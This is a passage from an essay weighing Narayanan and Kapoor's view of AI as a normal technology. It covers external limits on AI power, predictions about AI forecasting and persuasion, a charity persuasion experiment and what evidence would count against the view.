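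Their argument depends on those obstacles staying in place. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, and the "should be" makes this partly a recommendation. A company that lets an AI agent spend money without approval removes one of these limits, and its competitors may feel they have to do the same. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, mentions profit and the AI race between the United States and China as pressures that could speed up adoption.

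Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues counts somewhat against the second prediction, because the AI was better than the canvassers at getting people to donate, which costs them money. However, the canvassers were not a team with simple software, and donors may have felt that giving was in their interest. Superforecasters still had a lead in October 2025, which fits the first prediction. In a stronger test, the human forecasters could work as a team and use AI.

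In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They added that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one. They don't think a disappointing model supports their view or an impressive one refutes it, because their claim is about how slowly effects follow from new capabilities. Stronger evidence against their view would be an organisation that adopted a new system and, within months, could do things its competitors could not copy even after buying the same system.
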